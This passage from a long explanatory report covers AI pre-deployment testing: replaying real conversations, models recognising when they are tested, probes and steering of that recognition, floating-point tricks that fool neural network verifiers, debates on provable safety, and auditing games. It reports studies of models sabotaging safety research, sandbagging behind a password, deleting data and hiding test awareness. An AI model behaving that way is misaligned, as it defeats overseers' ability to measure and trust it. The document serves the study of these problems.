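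The largest errors came mostly from the environment. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, but with a perfect environment no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in that case. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this difference.

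This result surprised them. It is good news, because engineers can repair software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But it comes from successive models in one product over a few months, when the inputs had little time to change.

They also tried much older inputs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With these inputs, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations, and correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Researchers without access to private records could therefore still get a rough forecast.

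### Simulated tools and real targets

Reproducing the environment is harder when the model can act. A coding assistant may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each result can depend on files or websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would solve this, but it could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. To measure realism, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, about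 what guessing would give. The candidate model might still notice a difference, since it may well be more capable than the judge.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and leave too much of the real world in the test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests. A model can harm a real organisation even if it believes the organisation is simulated, so the test software has to block access to real systems. The results of such a test are also hard to interpret, because a model's attack on a company it believes testers invented may be weak evidence of what it would do to one it knew was real.

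### Rare failures and new uses

Even a perfect replay is a sample, so the limits on what a test without failures can show apply here too. With about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, the search for new kinds of misbehaviour could rule out only those more common than about three in 100,000, and only if it catches anything that appears at least ten times. A behaviour just below that limit would occur nearly 3,000 times in 100 million conversations.

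More data from old conversations won't help with new uses. If the candidate is the first model that can run an online shop unaided, hardly anyone will have asked its predecessor to do so, so the replay will contain almost no such requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. They recommend keeping traditional stress tests for rare and severe failures.

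### When recognising a test matters

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, whether or not its behaviour changes. A little algebra shows when it distorts a result. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate a when it takes a situation for a test and at rate b when it takes it for real use. It takes a share t of test situations for tests, and a share u of real ones. If nothing else differs, then

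rate in the test − rate in use = (t − u)(a − b).

The distortion disappears if suspecting a test does not change the model's behaviour (a = b). It also disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings (t = u), however much that suspicion changes its behaviour.

Williams and colleagues measured something close to t and u for GPT-5.2. They showed complete conversations to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the model's own reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it pursues the intended goals) and for reasoning about who might be checking its work.

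| Measure | Real use | Traditional tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fresh copy calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about who is checking its work | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

In the replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. To see why this could matter, suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and otherwise misbehaves 1% of the time. If it suspects a test in 99% of traditional test cases (t = 99%) and 5% of real use (u = 5%), it would misbehave in 0.01% of the test cases and 0.95% of real use. In a replay with t = 14%, it would misbehave 0.86% of the time, which is close enough to the real rate for most purposes.

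These figures probably make the replay look a little better than it is. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, and it might have detected a mismatch if another model had written the earlier replies. The high figures for traditional tests may also exaggerate the problem, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not have done so unprompted while it worked.

The fresh copy seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in 37 open models. The researchers scored each model by how often it would rank a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Twenty-four models beat chance, and the best reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The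 researchers then used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, such as real requests laid out like benchmark questions. The best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model from Google, fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Much of the models' apparent ability to recognize tests came from the formatting, which testers can change.

### A convincing office and a suspicious task

Better formatting won't help if the task itself looks like a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem when it tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The tests, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), used a simulated version of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in which another model played the user and the tools.

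To check the environment separately from the task, the institute summarised ordinary tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code and ran them again in the simulation. It then showed models a real session beside a simulated one and asked them to identify the test. Most did no better than guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But when the simulation contained an opportunity for sabotage, the models usually identified it as the test. Their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes and the sensitive subject, so they were probably recognising the test from the task.

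Souly and colleagues point out that this kind of suspicion may be harmless. If the same sensitive tasks came up in real use, the model would be just as suspicious there, which is the case t = u. The argument is sound but needs evidence that real opportunities for sabotage look as suspicious as invented ones. The institute compared its sabotage scenarios with ordinary coding sessions because it had no recordings of real opportunities. Without such recordings, nobody can measure u for the situations that matter most.

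The institute found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when it predicts with high confidence that nobody will catch it, and their scenarios could have missed such behavior.

Suspicion is also hard to count. When the tested model writes that it is in a test, the model that plays the user can rewind the conversation and try a different approach, so the final version may not contain the earlier remark. Souly and colleagues therefore report rates for the final version, for any version and for the average over all versions. Averaged over all versions, and without extended reasoning, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%.

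### What models leave unsaid

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an AISI comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned a test spontaneously in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Anyone who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

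Developers still rely on such remarks because they are easy to count. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the company's new model mentions a test in its safety tests and in WildChat conversations. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, where the model sometimes says that the user is trying to bypass them. Reflection AI warns that the absence of such remarks isn't evidence that the model is unaware of being tested. This warning also applies to the company's tests for behaviour such as resisting shutdown, where it discards runs if a judge model finds signs of evaluation awareness. The judge can detect only awareness that shows in the transcript.

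### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Everything so far concerns t and u. If a equals b, none of it distorts the result, so the effect on behaviour deserves at least as much attention.

The simplest experiment is to tell the model what kind of situation it is in. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with various added sentences. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Adding a statement that a grader would assess the answer reduced compliance to 13.2%, as expected if models behave better in tests. But adding a statement that the situation was real reduced it further, to 12.2%. Perhaps any reminder that an answer matters makes models refuse more often. A model may also not treat the added statement as true, so these experiments measure the effect of a sentence more than the effect of recognizing a test or a real situation.

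In another experiment, one model received 2,587 requests in two versions, one real and one hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% in the hypothetical version. Compliance hardly changed, at 11.2% and 11.4%, because the model gave more ambiguous answers instead. Whether that makes the model less safe depends on what the ambiguous answers contain.

*Steering* addresses the question more directly, because it changes the model's internal state without changing the wording. Researchers find a direction in the hidden state that separates "test" from "real use" and push the model along it while it works. Nayan and colleagues did this at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing towards "test" raised the success rate of harmful requests and pushing towards "real use" lowered it, by up to 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect.

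This is the study's best evidence that a and b differ, but the difference runs in the opposite direction from the usual worry. By this measure, a model that detected a test would look worse than it is in use, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that benchmark scores overstate safety. The evidence comes from one small model, and the push may have changed more than the model's representation of its situation.

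Other studies also disagree. Donnelly and colleagues report that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions in one experiment, but had at most small effects on open models' answers in another. The effect probably depends on the model and the behaviour, so testers can't apply a correction from someone else's experiment. A single awareness score isn't enough either. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models and found only one significant correlation among the 15 pairs: models that were better at spotting tests changed their answers less when the wording changed.

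### Looking for recognition inside the model

If models don't reliably say that they recognise a test, their internal activity might show it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six open models with a probe built from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair says something like "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". With h for the hidden state at the last word or word fragment, the probe's direction is the average difference

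v = (1/16) Σ (h<sub>real</sub> − h<sub>test</sub>),

and a new prompt gets a score according to how far its own hidden state points along v.

At the best layer of each model, the scores separated WildChat conversations from the prompts of an honesty benchmark more than 70% of the time, on the same ranking measure as before. But the two sets also differ in topic and format, so the probe may have picked up something other than whether a prompt was a test. At least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no awareness of a test, and the correlation between probe scores and stated awareness stayed below 0.19. For most of the models, a random direction did at least as well. This could mean that the models recognise tests without saying so, or that the probe doesn't measure recognition. To tell which, researchers need cases where they already know what the model recognised.

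Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such cases. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning, so that the symbol became the only visible sign of that belief. The trained model added § to 99.7% of its answers on a standard knowledge exam and to 14.8% of its replies in WildChat. When they told the model in its instructions that the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset where they tested this.

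The team used the symbol as an answer key to test three ways of reading the model's internal activity before the symbol appeared. The first was a set of ten probes, including the kind that Heidari and colleagues used. The second, the Jacobian Lens, translates hidden states into the words they make more likely. The third, the Activation Oracle, is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about hidden states. Across four datasets, the median score was 0.661 for the best probe, 0.717 for the best version of the Jacobian Lens and 0.632 for the best version of the Activation Oracle, where 0.5 is guessing. These scores overstate how well the methods work, because the team picked the best versions after seeing the results.

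One probe scored 0.931 on a reasoning benchmark, but the prompts in that benchmark begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the symbol with a score of 0.973.

A probe can do much better when its training and test questions are alike. Nayan and colleagues trained one on a set of questions about whether developers were watching. The probe still scored at least 0.98 on reworded versions, although the rewording cut Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy on the questions from 57.5% to 33.8%. This shows that the probe could still read the information from the model, but a tester needs a probe that works on conversations unlike those in its training data.

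The symbol is an imperfect standard for checking a probe, because it followed exam-style cues much more closely than signs of a safety test and appeared in only 5.0% of answers to one standard set of harmful requests. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a probe could detect a model that recognises a safety test, which is what most testers want to know.

### Suppressing recognition

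Testers could also try to remove recognition instead of measuring it. Donnelly and colleagues steered their model towards "real use" along one of the probe directions. The rate of the symbol fell from 5.0% to 0.2% on the harmful requests and from 63.2% to 37.9% on the reasoning benchmark, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on the knowledge exam, where the cues were most obvious. Telling the model that the conversation was not an evaluation worked better, but only because this model treated the statement as true. A model that has learned to treat such statements as unreliable might become more likely to classify the conversation as a test.

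The direction that worked best for steering was useless for detection, with a median score of 0.485 at the position where the probes did best. As the parasite features showed, an intervention can work through a part of the hidden state that the model doesn't normally rely on. A tester who suppresses the symbol, or any other outward sign, therefore can't assume that the recognition behind it is gone.

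Heidari and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Steering models towards "test" made them talk about tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering them towards "real use" did not reliably make them talk about tests less, mainly because they rarely mentioned tests to begin with. Strong steering in either direction could also damage the output, and some settings made one model return nothing. Researchers who steer a model therefore need to check that it can still do ordinary tasks.

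### Explanations found on test prompts

An explanation found on selected prompts can fail in use for the same reasons as a test score. One reason is that the inputs were the wrong ones. For example, Donnelly and colleagues tried four directions built from invented pairs like "real user" and "AI evaluator". At the position where the probes did best overall, all four scored below chance on WildChat. Checking them only on more invented pairs would not have revealed this.

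Whether a mechanism operates can depend on the environment. On a set of multiple-choice safety questions, the trained model added its symbol to 0.5% of answers when it had no special instructions, and to 18.9% when the instructions named it as a member of the invented family. Anyone who studied it without those instructions would have seen very little of this behaviour. Researchers could likewise miss mechanisms if they analyse a model without the instructions and tools that its customers' software supplies.

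Interpretability results can also mislead researchers if the model recognizes the test. Suppose a team wants to know how a model refuses harmful requests, and finds a circuit that accounts for its refusals on a safety benchmark. Suppressing the circuit stops the refusals, and amplifying it brings them back. But if the circuit responds to the benchmark's format, it may stay inactive when a customer makes the same request in the middle of a long, untidy conversation. The explanation would then be faithful on every benchmark prompt but wrong about how the model behaves in use. More interventions on the same prompts would not reveal the error, because the circuit does control refusals on those prompts.

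The remedy is much the same as for evaluation. Researchers could repeat their interventions on openings from real conversations, using WildChat if they have no access to private records. To separate the causes of any drop in success, they could change only the prompts and then only the surrounding software, as Williams and colleagues did. This would be slow because long conversations are harder to analyse. The tidy prompts would still be useful for first finding the mechanism.

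Proofs are less vulnerable to a model recognising that it is being tested. If a property holds for every input in a stated set, it holds for those inputs whatever the network has inferred about its situation. However, someone can build a network that behaves differently when run with different arithmetic from the verifier's. A proof that the email assistant's filter blocks attachments from a certain folder holds even if the model behind the filter suspects a test, provided that customers run the filter the verifier analysed.

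## Checking what a proof assumes about the machine and the world

A proof about a filter applies to the product customers run only if that product behaves like the mathematical object the verifier analysed. The proof can't show that it does, and making sure of it is harder than it sounds. Someone has to check the computer's arithmetic, the software around the verified part and, if the claim is about harm, the people and things that the product affects.

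### Rounding errors

Verifiers for neural networks usually treat the network as a calculation with exact real numbers. Computers mostly run networks with *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Imagine a calculator that keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,001 to 1,000, so

(1,000 + 1) − 1,000 = 0, but (1,000 − 1,000) + 1 = 1.

A network adds up thousands of products, and because the computer rounds as it adds, the order of the additions can change the total. That order can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs the computer processes at once, and on some systems it varies from run to run. Two machines running the same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same photograph.

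These differences are usually tiny, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that they can make a proved claim false. They used image classifiers trained to resist small changes and a complete verifier called MIPVerify. Their search had three steps:

1. Adjust the brightness of a photograph until the verifier only just accepts that small changes can't alter the network's answer.
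2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a different answer.
3. Add minute random changes to that image, still within the permitted limit, until rounding errors tip the real network into the wrong answer.

According to the verifier, no such image exists. Jia and Rinard tried five ways of computing the network's main layers, all available in the widely used PyTorch library. Each rounds differently, so each needed its own search. Jia and Rinard also got a false result from CROWN, an incomplete verifier, but for this they had to design the network as well as the input.

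An ordinary photograph will rarely be so close to the limit, so the first attack matters mainly when somebody can choose the input very carefully. The second is more worrying for a company that relies on a verifier's certification when it accepts a network from an outside supplier.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) took the supplier problem further in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic, and *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can give on its actual hardware and software. Running the verifier itself in exact arithmetic helps only with theoretical soundness.

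Their rounding example uses the 64-bit numbers common in scientific computing. Evaluated from left to right, 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>53</sup> gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. The result also depends on precision, since 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> is 0 with 32-bit numbers and 1 with 64-bit numbers.

The team built networks for recognising handwritten digits that work normally under some kinds of arithmetic and fail under others. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another, running on a graphics chip, classified 98.11% correctly when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one.

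The team then tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A verifier passed if it did not certify the faulty network on any of 100 images.

| What triggers the fault | Test environments in which the fault appeared | Verifier configurations that caught it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | One of the two precisions, as designed | 0 of 10 |
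| Order of additions, easiest case | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder case | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest case | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

None of the verifiers is sound in practice. Szász and colleagues think the ones that caught the harder case were lucky, because their bounds happened to be wide enough to include the wrong output. The hardest case never misbehaved in the environments they tried, but they argue a verifier should still catch it, since nobody can list every order of operations a complex system might use.

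All these networks were designed to fool the verifier, and the experiments don't show that a network trained without that intent would fail so badly. Rounding is a much smaller risk for an engineer checking her own network than for a company that buys one from a stranger.

One remedy is to fix the precision, the rounding rule and the order of operations in the deployed system, and have the verifier use the same order. Another is to use arithmetic with whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places, where rounding is easier to control. Szász and colleagues expect any practically sound verifier to need strong assumptions about where the network will run.

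A cruder option is to allow for the largest error that any order could cause. When a computer adds n numbers x<sub>i</sub>, the total rounding error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · Σ|x<sub>i</sub>|,

where u is the largest relative error in one rounding, or 2<sup>−53</sup> for 64-bit numbers. For the sum 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>53</sup>, this allows an error of about 4. A verifier would then have to accept any answer from −3 to 5, which includes both 0 and 1. For a thousand numbers no larger than 1, the allowance is only about one ten-billionth. The allowances grow from layer to layer, however, so a deep network might need bounds too loose to prove anything useful.

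### Bugs around verified software

Ordinary software better shows how a proof's assumptions fail when nobody is trying to make them fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and came with a computer-checked proof. The protocols that keep such servers in agreement are notoriously hard to program correctly.

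The team spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none. It found 16 bugs elsewhere:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment could make the tools accept an incorrect program |
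| Specification | 2 | A safety check in a Chapar example program could never fail |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make servers crash or hang. Many came from false assumptions about the environment in which the code ran. For example, Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not rule this out because it did not cover memory use.

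IronFleet shows how a specification can omit an important requirement. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer recognised repeated requests, which meant that a customer's payment might go through twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. The developers replied that they had known about this omission and that their definition of correctness did not include the requirement.

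These results support proof as a method because the team found no bugs in the verified protocols, whereas mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. The connecting code was only a few hundred lines long, so engineers know where to concentrate their tests. The team's testing toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but it was designed with those bugs in mind and might do worse on new ones. The study also covered only three research prototypes and left out faults in operating systems and hardware.

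Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes similar gaps in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. The formal specification covers the core of the protocol but not, for example, replacing a server or handling corrupted messages. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the study of the three verified systems supports it.

The email assistant's filter could fail in the same way. A proof that the filter blocks attachments from a certain folder assumes that every outgoing message passes through it. If the company later adds scheduled messages and sends them by another route, files from that folder will get out even though the proof is still correct.

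Testers who run the actual product also test its arithmetic, libraries and connecting code, even if nobody has listed them. Interpretability researchers often study a copy of the model on their own software, so they have to assume the customers' copy works the same way.

### Adding a model of the world

The filter's rule concerns only what the software sends. A claim that the assistant never harms anyone also depends on what people do with its messages. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to prove claims of this kind. A "guaranteed safe" system needs three things:

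- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In its probabilistic form, the guarantee for a system S is

Pr<sub>M</sub>[S violates the specification] ≤ p,

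where M is the world model, or every model in a set if the designers are unsure which is right. Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because testing can't rule out a system that recognises the test, or new situations that arise after release.

A car that brakes for obstacles shows what the world model contributes. Suppose its sensors see stationary obstacles 50 metres ahead. If we ignore reaction time, a car travelling at speed v stops within distance d when

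v²/(2μg) ≤ d,

where g is 9.8 m/s² and μ measures the grip of the tyres. On a dry road with μ = 0.7, this proves that the car can stop in time from 94 km/h. On ice with μ = 0.1, the same car would need 350 metres. The algebra is still right, but the model of the road is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend conservative models, which include more possibilities than are likely to occur. If the model allows any grip from 0.1 upwards, the proof covers icy roads, but the car can go no faster than about 36 km/h. They treat human behaviour similarly. The model can include everything a pedestrian might do, rather than a prediction of what she will do, and the system must be safe in each case. This may work for pedestrians, whose speed is limited. It works less well for a chatbot, because someone could misuse almost any useful answer.

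The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The filter's rule comes close to this level, since it doesn't matter what the recipient does.

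Verifiers can be ranked from 0 to 10, with automated red-teaming at level 4. Strong guarantees require at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the space it has not checked.

### When the model may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that the world is too complex to model, and they have three answers. One is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

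(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

With ε at one in a million, this gives 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps. Using the formula requires knowing ε, and if an engineer had to establish it from observation alone, the proof would depend on the kind of testing it was meant to improve on. By the 3/n rule, showing that ε is no more than one in a million takes about three million steps without an error, in conditions like those of real use.

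They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The argument is only partly convincing. A planner has to predict the course of events it is steering towards, while a safety proof has to cover every course the system might take. The planner's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't read or check.

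Their best answer is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator who reads "grip is at least 0.7" can ask whether that holds in winter. The same assumption is much harder to find in a car that engineers have tested only in summer.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong. If the car detects ice, it can hand control to a simpler backup system. Just switching off the controller wouldn't work in a moving car. The warning also has to come early enough, since a car travelling at 94 km/h that detects ice only 50 metres before an obstacle won't stop in time.

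### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon have world models good enough for the threats that matter most. His first concern is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to put into such a system. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this covered only faults in the program. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of that risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate to about 40%.

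A model with the right rules still needs accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation of one very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect theory of physics would not solve this problem. They suggest inferring the missing facts from observation, with cautious allowances for uncertainty.

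Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that her machine matches the one in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive, continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept and which could create security problems of their own. This is a serious difficulty for Dalrymple and colleagues' hope that rivals who don't trust each other could rely on shared proofs. They propose hardware that reveals tampering, but someone would have to inspect that hardware too.

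His virus example is strongest against the most ambitious version of the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that would verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harm stays below a cautious limit. This needs a model of how molecules cause disease, which biologists don't have. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. It could compare each order with a list of those pathogens, and a proof about that comparison needs very little biology. The synthesiser would not stop a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

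### Omohundro's reply

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, accepted most of Dickson's specific points in a reply but drew a different conclusion. No method can settle every question about every possible program, but Omohundro argues that engineers don't need one, because they can design their systems to be easy to verify. An AI system could also be required to supply a proof with each design or action, and trusted software would accept only those whose proofs pass. This works even if nobody trusts the AI system, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

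He also disputes that a proof requires a detailed simulation. Consider a mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k. Its total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes, so its distance from the centre can never exceed √(2E/k). This holds for all time, and nobody has to calculate the motion step by step. The same idea can give strong guarantees for many engineered systems, but nobody knows of a comparable quantity that limits the harm a virus or a conversation can do.

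Omohundro's main example is bridges. Engineers design them using rules about loads and materials, without simulating every atom, and bridges rarely collapse. He proposes writing such rules in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, so software can confirm that a new design follows them.

But the history of bridges also supports Dickson. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory. A proof that a bridge follows the rules is valuable now because people spent a long time finding out which rules work. No such record exists for AI systems that give medical advice or negotiate with people.

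Omohundro and Dickson disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Omohundro mainly wants to protect infrastructure, for example with hardware that can't leak its secret keys. Dickson agrees that verified code will be important for power plants and water treatment. They differ over how much of the danger from AI this would remove. For example, even if a power station's software is proven to have no security holes, an AI system could still persuade an operator to open the door.

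### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a more general criticism in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He wants safety researchers to use formal verification among other methods, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it. One of his reasons is that language models are still far too large to verify. He also says that conclusions that assume exact real numbers are irrelevant to models that use rounded ones. This last claim is too strong for ordinary use, where rounding errors are small, but it is fair where an attacker may be involved.

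His main objection is that a world model only replaces the question of whether the AI system is safe with the question of whether the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on *threat modelling*, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

This objection is fair, but moving a problem can make it easier. In the braking example, "Is this car safe?" becomes "How slippery can this road get?", which engineers know how to investigate. For a chatbot, "Is this answer harmful?" becomes "What will every possible reader do with it?", which is no easier to answer. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is therefore much stronger for systems that act through people than for machines whose physics engineers understand.

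He supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that this can replace work on the safety of general AI systems. Handwritten or generated programs won't match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people will keep using learned models. A verified tool can also become part of an unverified system. If someone repeatedly asks a planning tool what to do next and passes its answers to a robot, the result is an agent, and the tool's proof doesn't cover the robot's actions.

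### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That forecast looks roughly right for mathematics. AI systems now write research-level proofs in Lean, so a computer can check them without anyone having to trust the author. Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help with writing proofs, but he thought the main difficulty was building models and collecting data.

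Making proofs cheaper to write should help most with software. Fonseca and colleagues estimated that verified communication code would have prevented about half of the bugs they found in the connecting layer. Few developers would have paid for this when specialists had to write every proof by hand, but an AI system might do it cheaply. It could also prove limits on memory use, or that rounding on a particular chip doesn't change a network's answer. Each proof removes an assumption that someone would otherwise have to test.

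The gain is smaller for large neural networks, because there may be no short proof to find. Max Tegmark, another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, described a possible solution in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated method extracted Python code from a small network that had learned to add. Tegmark's team then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. A company could get this guarantee by using the code in place of the network. If it kept the network, it would still have to show that the network and the code always give the same answer. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and nobody has extracted a complete program from a frontier model.

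AI systems can also help people write specifications and world models, but a proof checker doesn't check whether either is right. It would accept a proof that a car stops in time on a dry road whether or not the road is dry. An AI system could suggest that the model should include ice, and it could analyse measurements of real roads far faster than a person. But someone still has to take those measurements, and repeat them as tyres wear and the weather changes.

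## Measuring how reliable the tools are and combining their results

An engineer who measures the grip of a road can first try her gauge on a surface whose grip she knows. People who look for hidden defects in an AI system rarely have such a surface. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the audit may have missed something, and the result looks the same either way. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a post that grew out of an audit of Claude Opus 4, names this as one of two major challenges for such audits. (The other is how much of researchers' time they take.)

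A tool that gives a yes-or-no answer has a *sensitivity*, the share of defective systems it flags, and a *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound systems it flags. When researchers don't know which ordinary systems are defective, they can learn about these rates in three ways. They can plant a known property in a model and see whether the tool finds it, run the tool on a random network where there is nothing to find, or compare several tools with one another.

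### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one group trains some models to have a defect, and another group tries to work out which ones have it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used such a game to study sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three did not sandbag. Any of the five could also have harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged the other three models, so it classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, compared with an average of two and a half from tossing a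 coin for each model.

The most useful technique was to train a model on a single correct answer from the test, which restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. But this sometimes also improved the models that were not sandbagging, so a developer could use it to remove hidden underperformance without learning whether there had been any.

Anthropic's auditors did much better in an easier game. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two sound models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does this job in the company's real audits then read the reports and the most suspicious conversations and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

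On its own, the agent singled out only one saboteur. It scored most of the incriminating conversations correctly, but these scores did not stand out in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which contained other odd behaviour. This was also an easy test, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

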